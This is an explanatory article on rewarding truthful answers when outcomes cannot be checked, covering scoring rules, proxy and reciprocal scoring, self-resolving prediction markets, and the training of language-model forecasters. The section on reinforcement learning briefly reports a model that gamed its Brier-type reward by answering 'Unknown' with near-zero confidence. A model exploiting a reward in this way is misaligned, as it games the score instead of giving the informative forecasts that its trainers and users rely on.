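# Rewarding truthfulness on questions whose answers cannot be checked

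## What kinds of question lack a checkable answer?

Information elicitation without verification is the problem of getting truthful answers from people or AI models when whoever requests the answers cannot check them. Economists and computer scientists have worked on it since the early 2000s. In a typical case, a health ministry during the COVID-19 pandemic asks a panel of epidemiologists how many deaths a month of closed schools would prevent. The answer is the difference between the number of deaths with schools open and the number with schools closed, and the ministry can observe only one of these. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asked teams of experienced forecasters about the effect of pandemic policies on deaths, and described such questions as "otherwise unanswerable".

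The ministry would like to pay for good answers, because a careful estimate takes more work than a careless one. Paying a weather forecaster this way is easy, because the fee can be calculated from the forecast and the next day's weather. The calculation uses a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by stating the probability they actually believe. A weather forecast has a *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer available to whoever hands out the reward. It also *resolves*, meaning that its answer is eventually settled in public. The ministry's question never resolves. The ministry can only compare what one *respondent* on its panel says with what the others say, or with some substitute for the missing number.

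### Why the check is missing

Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 payment schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and sorts these problems into four situations, based on who can observe the answer and when.

| Who can observe the answer, and when | Lehmann's examples |
|---|---|
| Only the respondent, ever | Side effects in a drug trial; the consequences of a policy not chosen; outcomes so distant that the payer may not live to see them |
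| The respondent now, the payer later | Demand for a product next quarter |
| The respondent in the past, nobody now | The scene of a crime, as eyewitnesses saw it |
| The payer later, when the reward has lost its value | The bankruptcy of the firm that owes the reward; a global catastrophe |

The quarterly sales forecast belongs in the table because nobody can check it when the question is asked, but the payer can wait and pay when the figures arrive. Whether the firm goes bankrupt that quarter is also known on time, but a reward tied to that outcome still produces worthless answers. The employee can collect a bonus at the end of the quarter only if the firm survives, so reporting zero risk of collapse pays best, whatever the employee believes. Experts on pandemics or other catastrophes have the same incentive.

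The top row of the table mixes different kinds of cases. A patient with a headache has direct access to it, and nobody else does. An expert on school closures has no such access to the deaths that did not happen and must rely on studies, models and experience with earlier epidemics. The word "observe" applies only loosely to both. Even the headache is less private than it seems, because, as Lehmann points out, one patient's side effects are evidence about what the drug does to people in general, and so about what other patients will report.

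The effect of an action can never be observed directly, because it is the difference between what happens if the action is taken and what happens if it isn't, and only one of these occurs. A randomized trial can estimate a drug's average effect by giving it to some patients and withholding it from similar ones. But a country that closes its schools in a given spring cannot also keep them open that spring, so there is no such comparison for its decision.

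Questions about the year 2200 will have answers, but nobody can check them yet. Scoring a hundred-year forecast in the ordinary way means "waiting a century to see what happens", as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* puts it. Short-term proxies are not much help where the stakes are highest. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes forecasting on threats to humanity's survival as a field with slow feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes.

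Some answers could be checked, but doing so would take more work than anyone will do. Examples include repeating every published psychology experiment or checking every label on a hundred million images. Other answers can't be checked because the evidence has vanished. An eyewitness may remember the face at the window, but the police cannot go back and look, and for most of the past there is no eyewitness.

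Contested questions are harder to place, because more observation would not settle them. Faltings (2023), in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, separates objective data, such as a temperature reading, from subjective data, such as hotel reviews. Reviewers apply different criteria, so a hotel has no single true quality, and the buyer of the reviews wants the distribution of opinions. This approach is sensible for hotels but fits ethics badly. Someone who wonders whether capital punishment is wrong does not usually want to know what share of people think so, and philosophers disagree about whether there is anything further to know. Interpretive judgments, such as whether a poem is ironic or how insightful an explanation is, fall somewhere between hotel reviews and ethics. *Improving judgments of existential risk* lists the insightfulness of explanations among the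 topics that resist objective scoring.

Finally, a question may have no answer at all. "How many people would have died if the government had acted differently?" has no answer until someone specifies what the government would have done instead. A panel can still give confident numbers, and those numbers may even cluster, so a question with no answer can look to the payer like one with a hidden answer.

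### Open questions that turn out to resolve

A question can have a checkable answer even if nobody has managed to answer it yet. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which would mean that a well-known approximation to the count of prime numbers is about as accurate as it could be. The Riemann hypothesis stood open for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several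 separately written programs had checked the proof itself.

Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could score for years can now be scored. *Riemann Hypothesis*, a 2021 essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, put the chance that the hypothesis was true at 90%, in line with the site's users at the time. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* shows 63 forecasters at 92%, on the condition that the hypothesis was proved or disproved by 2100. Both probabilities look good after the announced proof, but the predicted dates look too late. In 2021 the users' median year for a settlement was 2067. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the site's projection was still in the 2040s in July 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that it was 2035 only days before the announcement.

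One problem being settled earlier than predicted does not show that those forecasters reasoned badly. The 2021 essay offered two rough methods, one based on the growth of effort spent on the problem and the other on how often famous prize problems are solved. Its formulas imply chances of roughly 10% and 7%, respectively, that the problem would be settled by the time it was, and events with a 7% chance do happen. The proof gives these forecasters a result to score their predictions against, which forecasters on the year 2200 or the unopened schools do not have.

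The proof also changed which answers count as too laborious to check, because whether an answer is checkable depends partly on its form. Häggström puts the AI's written explanation at more than 250,000 pages, which no referee will read. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker went through the full exported proof in under half an hour.

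Nobody can reliably predict which open questions will be resolved soon, either. Mowshowitz recounts that after the announcement, betting odds that P versus NP (a central open problem about which computations are feasible) would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which he thought was an overreaction. This uncertainty is useful to someone designing a reward. Lehmann observes that a proper scoring rule still encourages honesty when a check is unlikely, as long as the chance is above zero. Someone who pays for forecasts but can afford to repeat only one study in ten can still ask for honest forecasts about all ten. The argument doesn't apply to questions that have no chance of being checked.

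### Sincerity, accuracy and agreement

"Truthful" can mean several things that a reward has to keep separate. *Sincerity* is reporting what one believes, whether or not it is correct. *Accuracy* is reporting what is true. *Agreement* is reporting what others report.

Sincere people are often wrong, sometimes even when they have excellent evidence. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a conjecture about whole numbers, and extensive computation later supported it. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. A mathematician who endorsed it in 1950 because of the calculations would have been sincere but wrong.

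Faltings gives an example in which rewarding agreement encourages an insincere report. A passenger flies with an airline known for its excellent service, but the plane is eight hours late and the baggage is lost. If the passenger's reward depends on matching another customer's rating, the passenger does best by giving a good rating, since most other customers were presumably treated well. That rating is false as a description of this flight, but it may describe the airline's usual service more accurately than a complaint would.

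Waggoner and Chen's *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013) showed that paying people for how closely their answers match elicits the correct answer according to *common knowledge*, meaning what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. That is enough for labeling a photograph of a dog. But the lost suitcase is not common knowledge, and neither is evidence that only one epidemiologist on the panel has seen, which may be what the ministry is paying for.

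Most payers want accurate answers, but they cannot reward accuracy directly without ground truth. Most methods in this field therefore reward sincerity instead, in the hope that many sincere answers together will be accurate, though this needs to be justified separately.

### What a respondent knows, and what a reward does

A *signal* is a respondent's private evidence or impression, such as a headache or an epidemiologist's reading of the data from one city. The respondent's *prior* is the probability they give each possible answer before receiving the signal, and their *posterior* is the revised probability afterwards. Waggoner and Chen describe the revision using a list of all the ways the world might be. The signal rules some of them out, and the respondent spreads belief over the rest in the same proportions as before. Many methods also assume a *common prior*, which means that all respondents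 started with the same probabilities and differ only in the signals they received. Real panels seldom meet this assumption exactly.

In this model, the absence of ground truth means that payments can depend on the reports, and perhaps on what the designer knows about the respondents' information, but not on which world is actual. If respondents would give the same reports in two different worlds, they earn the same payments in both, even if the reports are right in one and wrong in the other.

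Each person's payment depends on other people's reports, so respondents are playing a game. The usual way to predict how they will play is to look for an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. In a *truthful equilibrium*, each respondent does best by being sincere if the others are sincere. But there may be other equilibria. Faltings imagines people who label images and are paid for matching each other. If they all type "horse" for every picture, they are in an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which everyone gets paid, no one gains by looking at the picture, and the labels are useless.

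All of this assumes that respondents care only about the reward. Lehmann's model explicitly assumes that the respondent has no stake in what the payer does with the answer, so it does not cover an adviser who wants the schools closed.

A paid person who hears the rule, or a promise about it, predicts what the others will say and picks the answer with the highest expected payment. A language model in training need not know the rule. It produces answers, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model answers in whatever way scored well on average. This is close enough to the game theorist's expected payment for much of the mathematics to carry over. An important practical difference is that a person can stay honest because they mistakenly believe honesty earns more, whereas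 training depends on the scores the program actually computes, including any errors in them.

### A worked example

Take the claim that closing the schools saved lives, and suppose that before looking at any evidence everyone on the panel gives it a probability of 0.8. Each respondent then receives one signal, "yes" or "no". If the claim is true, each has a 90% chance of a "yes"; if it is false, each has a 40% chance. Once the truth of the claim is fixed, one respondent's signal has no influence on another's. For a single respondent in 100 such situations, the expected counts are these:

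| | Signal "yes" | Signal "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Claim false | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The signal is "yes" in 80% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80). The posteriors come from the columns. The claim is true in 72 of the 80 cases with a "yes", so a respondent who receives a "yes" believes the claim with probability 72/80 = 0.9. It is true in 8 of the 20 cases with a "no", so a respondent who receives a "no" believes it with probability 8/20 = 0.4.

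Each respondent can also work out what a randomly chosen peer is likely to hold. The peer has a "yes" with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, and the respondent weights these by the posterior:

- holding "yes": 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85
- holding "no": 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60

A respondent with a "no" thinks the claim is probably false but still expects 60% of colleagues to hold a "yes", while a respondent with a "yes" expects 85%. Their expectations differ because each respondent uses private evidence about the schools to judge what the others have seen. The payer will never learn whether the closure saved anyone, but can compare those expectations with what the others report.

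## How do scoring rules make honest forecasts pay, and why do they need an outcome?

A payer who will learn the answer doesn't need to compare respondents with each other. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and the payer will know by the evening whether it rained. An obvious scheme pays one dollar times the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecast of 70% then earns 70 cents if it rains and 30 cents if it doesn't, an average of 58 cents (0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30). But a forecast of 100% earns a dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, an average of 70 cents, so the scheme rewards exaggeration.

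The *Brier score* removes the problem by squaring the error. Write q for the reported probability and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if it rains and x = 0 if it stays dry. The forecaster's loss is (q − x)², so lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a certainty that comes true, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected results are these:

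| Reported probability | Linear payment | Brier loss | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

### The proof, and where the outcome enters it

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected loss is

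p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, which depends only on the belief. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. With p = 0.7, the unavoidable loss is 0.21, and claiming certainty adds 0.3² = 0.09. Small lies add very little, with a report of 0.72 adding only 0.0004.

Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, represents every proper rule with one picture. Each report amounts to a bet that pays one sum if it rains and another if it doesn't. The expected payment from each bet is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's belief, and the forecaster picks the bet whose line is highest at their own belief. The rule is proper exactly when each line is tangent to the same convex (bowl-shaped) curve at the probability reported. Under the linear payment, the line for 0%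 or the line for 100% is always highest, so everyone who thinks rain more likely than not says 100%.

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters could find it easier to study the grading system than the weather, and wanted a score that removed the incentive to do so. The original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so scores range from 0 to 2 and are double those from the version above. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

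I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and the statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory of such rules in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved the convex-curve theorem for very general kinds of forecast. The 2007 journal version is now the standard reference.

Gneiting and Raftery write the reward as S(P, x), where P is the forecast and x is what happened. Suppose the payer doesn't know x and bases the reward only on the report q, using some formula f(q). A respondent who reports q then expects f(q) whatever they believe. On the school-closure panel, the same report is therefore best for respondents who believe the claim with probability 0.9 and for those who believe it with probability 0.4. Honesty can be a best report for both only if f(0.9) = f(0.4), in which case neither loses by giving the other's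 answer.

The payer can replace x with something else, such as other forecasters' answers. The proof still holds, but it now guarantees an honest forecast of the substitute. If x is a ministry official's opinion, the best report is the probability that the official will say yes.

### Checking some of the answers

Scoring rules still reward honesty when the payer checks only some outcomes. Suppose the payer checks with probability c, independently of the report and the answer. The expected penalty for reporting q instead of p shrinks from (q − p)² to c(q − p)², which is still smallest at q = p. This is why Lehmann can recommend scoring rules to a payer who can afford to repeat only one study in ten.

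The incentive to be honest shrinks as checks become rarer. Suppose the payer offers $100 and deducts $100 times the Brier loss on each answer it checks. Claiming certainty on a belief of 0.7, rather than reporting 0.7, costs the forecaster an extra $9 on average if the payer always checks, 90 cents if it checks one answer in ten, and less than a cent if it checks one in a thousand. Dividing the deduction by c, the probability of a check, restores the $9, but the payer must then be able to deduct up to $1,000 in the one-in-ten case and $100,000 in the one-in-a-thousand case. If the payer never checks (c = 0), the expected penalty is zero however large the multiplier.

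Weak incentives probably reduce effort more than they reduce honesty. Suppose the claim about the schools could be checked. A respondent who looks at no evidence reports 0.8 and expects a loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. One who looks at the evidence will report 0.9 in 80% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.12. Looking therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.04, which is worth $4. If the payer checks only one answer in ten, the expected gain falls to 40 cents, and few epidemiologists will read a city's mortality data for that amount. They can honestly report 0.8 without looking, but the payer learns nothing from it. That is one reason to combine occasional checks with comparisons between respondents.

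### Large payments and cautious forecasters

Raising the stakes creates a problem because the proof assumes that forecasters care only about the average payment, while many people would accept a lower average in exchange for less risk. If a forecaster's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, someone who believes 0.7 does best under the $100 scheme by reporting about 0.65, because a report closer to 0.5 narrows the gap between the two possible payments. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, add that people may also distort their reports by giving probabilities more or less weight in their choices than the arithmetic calls for.

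Savage saw that large sums make experts think harder but also make their reports reflect their feelings about money. He hoped that small or even purely symbolic payments would be enough, as quoted in Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary that reproduces long passages of Savage's article.

Another remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Sandroni and Shmaya show that this keeps honesty optimal even when the payer knows nothing about the expert's attitude to risk. If the chance of the prize is one minus the Brier loss, a forecaster who believes 0.7 wins with probability 0.79 by being honest and 0.70 by claiming certainty, and both cautious and reckless forecasters prefer the higher chance. The method requires the forecaster to combine a private belief with the stated odds of a lottery according to the standard rules of probability. Healy describes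 the experimental evidence on whether people do so as mostly negative, though better where the lottery pays out by a scoring rule. A third approach is to measure each person's attitude to risk and correct the report afterwards. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, reports an experiment in which this was feasible.

None of this helps much with very small probabilities. A forecaster who thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance and reports zero loses, on average, a ten-billionth of a dollar under the $100 Brier scheme. The logarithmic score punishes a report of zero with an infinite fine, which nobody can collect. Savage considered pooling similar cases. Nobody could sensibly bet on whether one couple's next birth will be quadruplets, but a forecast of the number of quadruplet births in the next million is easy to score. Savage thought the relief "largely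 illusory", because an expert would take into account that the mother in this couple is young and herself a twin, and there are not a million mothers like her.

### Payments that depend on the answer

A random check leaves honesty intact only if it is equally likely whichever way the question turns out. Suppose the payment is worth a to the forecaster if the event happens and b if it doesn't, because the payer checks unevenly or because money is worth more in one case. The forecaster now minimizes pa(1 − q)² + (1 − p)bq², and the best report is

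q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This equals p only when a = b. For the employee asked about the firm's own bankruptcy, a = 0, so the best report is zero for any belief short of certainty. An outside party could hold the money and pay it out after the collapse, which would solve the problem for a single firm.

Nobody can keep the money safe through a global catastrophe, and even a partial loss of its value badly distorts the forecast. Someone who believes that a devastating pandemic has a 10% chance of happening, and that a dollar afterwards would be worth what ten cents is worth now, does best by reporting about 1%. The payer can't work back to the 10% without knowing what money would be worth to this forecaster after the disaster.

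### Forecasts that decide whether anyone checks them

Savage pointed out that a forecast can also go untested because someone acted on it. If a company will drill for oil regardless of what its geologist says, it can score the geologist's forecast by the oil it finds. If it drills only on a favorable report, some of the forecasts "may never be tested precisely because of his advice". Savage called this obstacle ubiquitous and gave other examples, such as an operation not performed and a student not admitted.

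Scoring only the wells that the company drills makes the problem worse, because it can reward a false report. Suppose the company drills when the reported chance of oil exceeds 50%, and pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss for each drilled well and nothing for the others. A geologist who believes the chance is 30% earns nothing by reporting 30%, but reporting 51% gets the well drilled and earns about $75 on average.

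A lottery can restore the incentive to report honestly. The company drills one in twenty of the sites the geologist advises against, chosen at random, and multiplies the payment by 20 when it does. The expected payment is then the same function of the report whether the advice is favorable or not, so the geologist gains nothing by steering the decision. However, the company has to drill some expensive dry holes.

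A ministry could in principle do the same with a future school closure. It would ask for two forecasts, deaths if the schools close and deaths if they stay open, then decide by lot whether to close them and score the forecast for the option chosen. The Brier score's squared error also works for quantities such as deaths, where forecasters do best by reporting their expected value. The difference between the two honest forecasts would be an estimate of the closure's effect. The lottery matters because if the ministry instead closed schools when an outbreak looked bad, "deaths if the schools close" would become a forecast about bad outbreaks. Few governments would accept such a lottery, and it is too late to hold one for closures that have already happened.

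### Language models trained on events that have resolved

Some of these difficulties disappear when the forecaster is a language model in training, because training favors whatever scores well on average and the model has no money to lose. But scoring still requires outcomes, and many of them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that a forecast is a probability, while each question resolves only to yes or no. If the true chance is 70% each time, it takes more than 300 independent questions to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a forecaster who says 70% and one who says 60%.

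Waiting for that many events would be slow, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used events that had already happened. A model can still be asked to forecast these events if they happened after its training data ends. The researchers had one language model write questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, from about 248,000 news articles. Another model filtered the questions, leaving about 52,000. Over 40% of the questions initially selected gave away the answer in their wording, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.

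Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right, and a second model compared the answer with the one in the article. The Brier-type reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.05² = 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns zero. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.0525, and the "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on q, so the honest probability is still the best one to state. Rewarding only correctness made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than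 if it had always stated a probability of zero.

The test set had 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets absent from the training data. The trained model, OpenForecaster8B, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size. It also gave more correct answers than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, though some other large models were more accurate. Its stated confidence also matched its success rate better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which contain no forecasts.

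Larger models forecast well over short periods without this special training. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50% but worse than the score of a group of expert forecasters. On a different set of 1,499 questions about late 2025, Bosse and colleagues measured 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5. AI agents also determined the outcomes of those questions, and a human who rechecked 100 found four errors.

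All of these outcomes came quickly. In Lu's data, questions resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. Chandak and colleagues gave their models news from up to a month before each question resolved, and accuracy still fell gradually from the May questions to the August ones.

For longer horizons they measured consistency instead of accuracy. They used an existing set of questions that resolve by 2028 and checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one. Their main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of inconsistency, but the detailed results in the appendix show 15% and 4%. On the check of an event against its opposite, the trained model did worse than the original, by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other. Even perfect consistency would not have shown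 that the forecasts were accurate, since a model that gives every event and its opposite 50% passes that check without any information about the future.

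## Can something else stand in for a missing outcome?

A scoring rule applied to a substitute for the missing outcome rewards an honest forecast of the substitute. To get an honest answer to the real question, the payer needs a substitute whose average value, as each respondent expects it, equals that respondent's probability for the real outcome. For example, someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that closing the schools saved lives must also expect the substitute to average 40%.

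### The group's average

One obvious stand-in is the average of everyone else's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) develops scoring rules that use a stand-in, or proxy, so that the payer can score forecasts immediately. On data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, the paper's proxy version of the Brier score was competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. Luck probably explains much of this, because an ordinary score over a few questions depends heavily on chance, and a group average varies less than a yes-or-no outcome.

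According to Lehmann, proxy scoring rewards honesty if everyone else is honest and respondents consider the combined forecast a better estimate of the truth than their own. But even a good proxy can have a bias that respondents can predict. On the school-closure panel, respondents with a "yes" signal believe the claim with probability 0.9, and those with a "no" signal believe it with probability 0.4. A respondent with a "no" signal expects 60% of colleagues to have a "yes" signal. If the colleagues are honest, their average report should be about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, so reporting 0.70 scores better than the honest 0.4. A respondent with a "yes" signal expects an average of 0.825 and scores best by reporting that instead of 0.9.

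The problem gets worse if respondents expect each other to reason this way. Once the reports are 0.825 and 0.70, the same calculation gives about 0.81 and 0.78. Each further step cuts the gap between them to a quarter of its size, and both reports converge to 0.8, the probability everyone gave before seeing any evidence.

Real people may not think that far ahead. Lehmann cites an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on forecasting unlikely events. Compared with no scoring, proxy scoring improved accuracy by about as much as the Brier score did.

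### Another group of skilled forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, the method Karger and colleagues proposed for pandemic policies, the organizer recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and find the same evidence, their best guess about its median is also their best guess about the truth.

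The paper illustrates this with three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if the other two know that Anna always does the modeling, they can win only by saying 500 million too. This works only if everyone who does the modeling gets the same number, which seems unlikely for a question like this.

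In a more formal model in the paper, forecasters can reach different findings but have no prior opinion. Each forecaster's best guess about everyone else's average is therefore their own finding. The members of the school panel do have a prior opinion, so they gain by moving their reports toward it.

Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know. This forecaster would do best to ignore the article if the other group is unlikely to find it. Their remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

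Their first study, in June 2021, tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. The 1,284 respondents in the final sample, from the survey site Prolific, forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in New York. One group competed for $100 prizes for the best Brier-type scores. Another competed for the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with top results in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

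The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower numbers are better.

| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across the whole forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Brier scoring and reciprocal scoring both produced clearly more accurate forecasts than the lottery. On the main measure, the middle forecast, the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). On the secondary measure, which used five points of each respondent's forecast range, reciprocal scoring was slightly less accurate than Brier scoring (p = 0.03).

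Lehmann objects that this experiment didn't test the method as proposed. Prolific respondents had to predict a panel they had good reason to think was more skilled, so trying to be accurate was a sensible way to match it. Two equally skilled groups predicting each other have less reason to treat the other's answer as a stand-in for the truth. The instructions support this objection, because they told respondents that the best way to win was "by being as accurate as possible". The questions also came with links to historical data, so the experiment was a weak test of whether people would report private knowledge.

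The second study did use two similar groups, each of about a dozen proven forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they estimated US COVID-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies, assuming that the policy began immediately and nothing else changed. The two groups' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. The median estimates were that keeping public schools closed would save 15,000 lives and that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save 48,000.

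Nobody can check those effects, but the teams also forecast deaths without any new policy. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. The error was about twice the estimated effect of the strongest package. For 2021 they gave a 95% chance that deaths would stay below 300,000, but the count had reached just under 317,000 by late September. Forecasts of policy effects could still be accurate when the baseline is wrong, but the close agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they are.

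Comparison with later research doesn't settle the matter either. Some studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, but several found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten would not have been very impressed by a perfect match with the best published study, since forecasters could have found that study and repeated its results.

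In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated that the two differed by 15% on average. Seven forecasters explained such reports by saying that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three said they thought they might have information that the other team lacked.

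### A later forecast in the same market

In a prediction market, people earn money by moving the market's forecast closer to the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the outcome with the market's last forecast.

Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds a private signal and reports a probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how much their report improved on the one just before it, judged by the final forecast. If the final probability is r, and a participant moved the forecast from q₀ to q, the payment is

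r log(q / q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

A later forecaster is a better stand-in than the group's average because they can combine the earlier evidence with their own. Suppose the first participant on the school question holds a "no" and honestly reports 0.4. A next participant who believes this report should forecast 0.6 if they hold a "yes" and 0.1 if they hold a "no". The first participant gives these cases chances of 60% and 40%, so they expect the next forecast to average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. This matches their own belief, whereas they expected the panel's average to be 0.70.

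But when reports influence the final forecast, participants have a new reason to lie. Suppose the first participant holds a "yes", believes the probability is 0.9, and knows that the next forecast will decide the payment. With natural logarithms and payments multiplied by $100, an honest report earns about $4 on average. Pretending to hold a "no" and reporting 0.4 earns about $16, because the next participant believes the report and lowers their own forecast. If two more people forecast before payment, their evidence offsets enough of the lie's effect that lying loses about 80 cents on average.

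This is why the last few participants get a flat fee. Anyone whose payment depends on the final forecast needs enough independent evidence to arrive after their report. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for a number of later reports that is enough whatever forecast the market reaches. For the school panel's signals, that number is 23. If the payer sets a 1 in 43 chance of closing the market after each report, the market will have 43 participants on average, and each participant will have a 42% chance of getting only the flat fee.

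With enough distance, honest reporting is what the paper calls a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, participants believe that the earlier reports were honest, update correctly, and expect to earn strictly less from any lie if the others are honest. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to repeat the starting forecast, but then nobody improves on it and the scored payments are zero.

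The result assumes a common prior and signals that are independent once the truth is fixed. It fails if, for example, an epidemiologist knows that a popular study is flawed but expects later participants to believe it. The epidemiologist does better by moving toward the study's conclusion, because the final forecast will probably follow it. The model also leaves out the cost of gathering evidence. The paper reports no experiment and describes tests with real participants as the most important next step.

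### A noisy answer with its errors removed

A colleague's answer is sometimes wrong, but a payer who knows how often can correct the score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) adapted this idea from machine learning, where researchers train models on data with some incorrect labels.

On the school panel, a colleague's signal is "no" in 10% of cases when the claim is true and "yes" in 40% of cases when it is false. If the payer used that signal as the outcome, a respondent with a "no" would do best by reporting 0.60, the chance that the colleague has a "yes". The corrected loss for a report q is

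- 1.2(1 − q)² − 0.2q² if the colleague says "yes"
- 1.8q² − 0.8(1 − q)² if the colleague says "no".

The weights come from the error rates. If the claim is true, the colleague says "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. The q² terms then cancel on average, leaving (1 − q)², which is the ordinary Brier loss for a true claim. If the claim is false, the average is q². The respondent therefore expects the same loss as if the payer knew the truth:

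| Report by a respondent who holds "no" | Loss if the colleague says "yes" | Loss if the colleague says "no" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The correction makes individual scores vary more. Someone who reports 0.9 and is paired with a colleague who answers "no" has a loss of 1.45, although an ordinary Brier loss never exceeds 1. The variation grows as the colleague's answers become less informative, because the formulas divide by one minus the sum of the two error rates.

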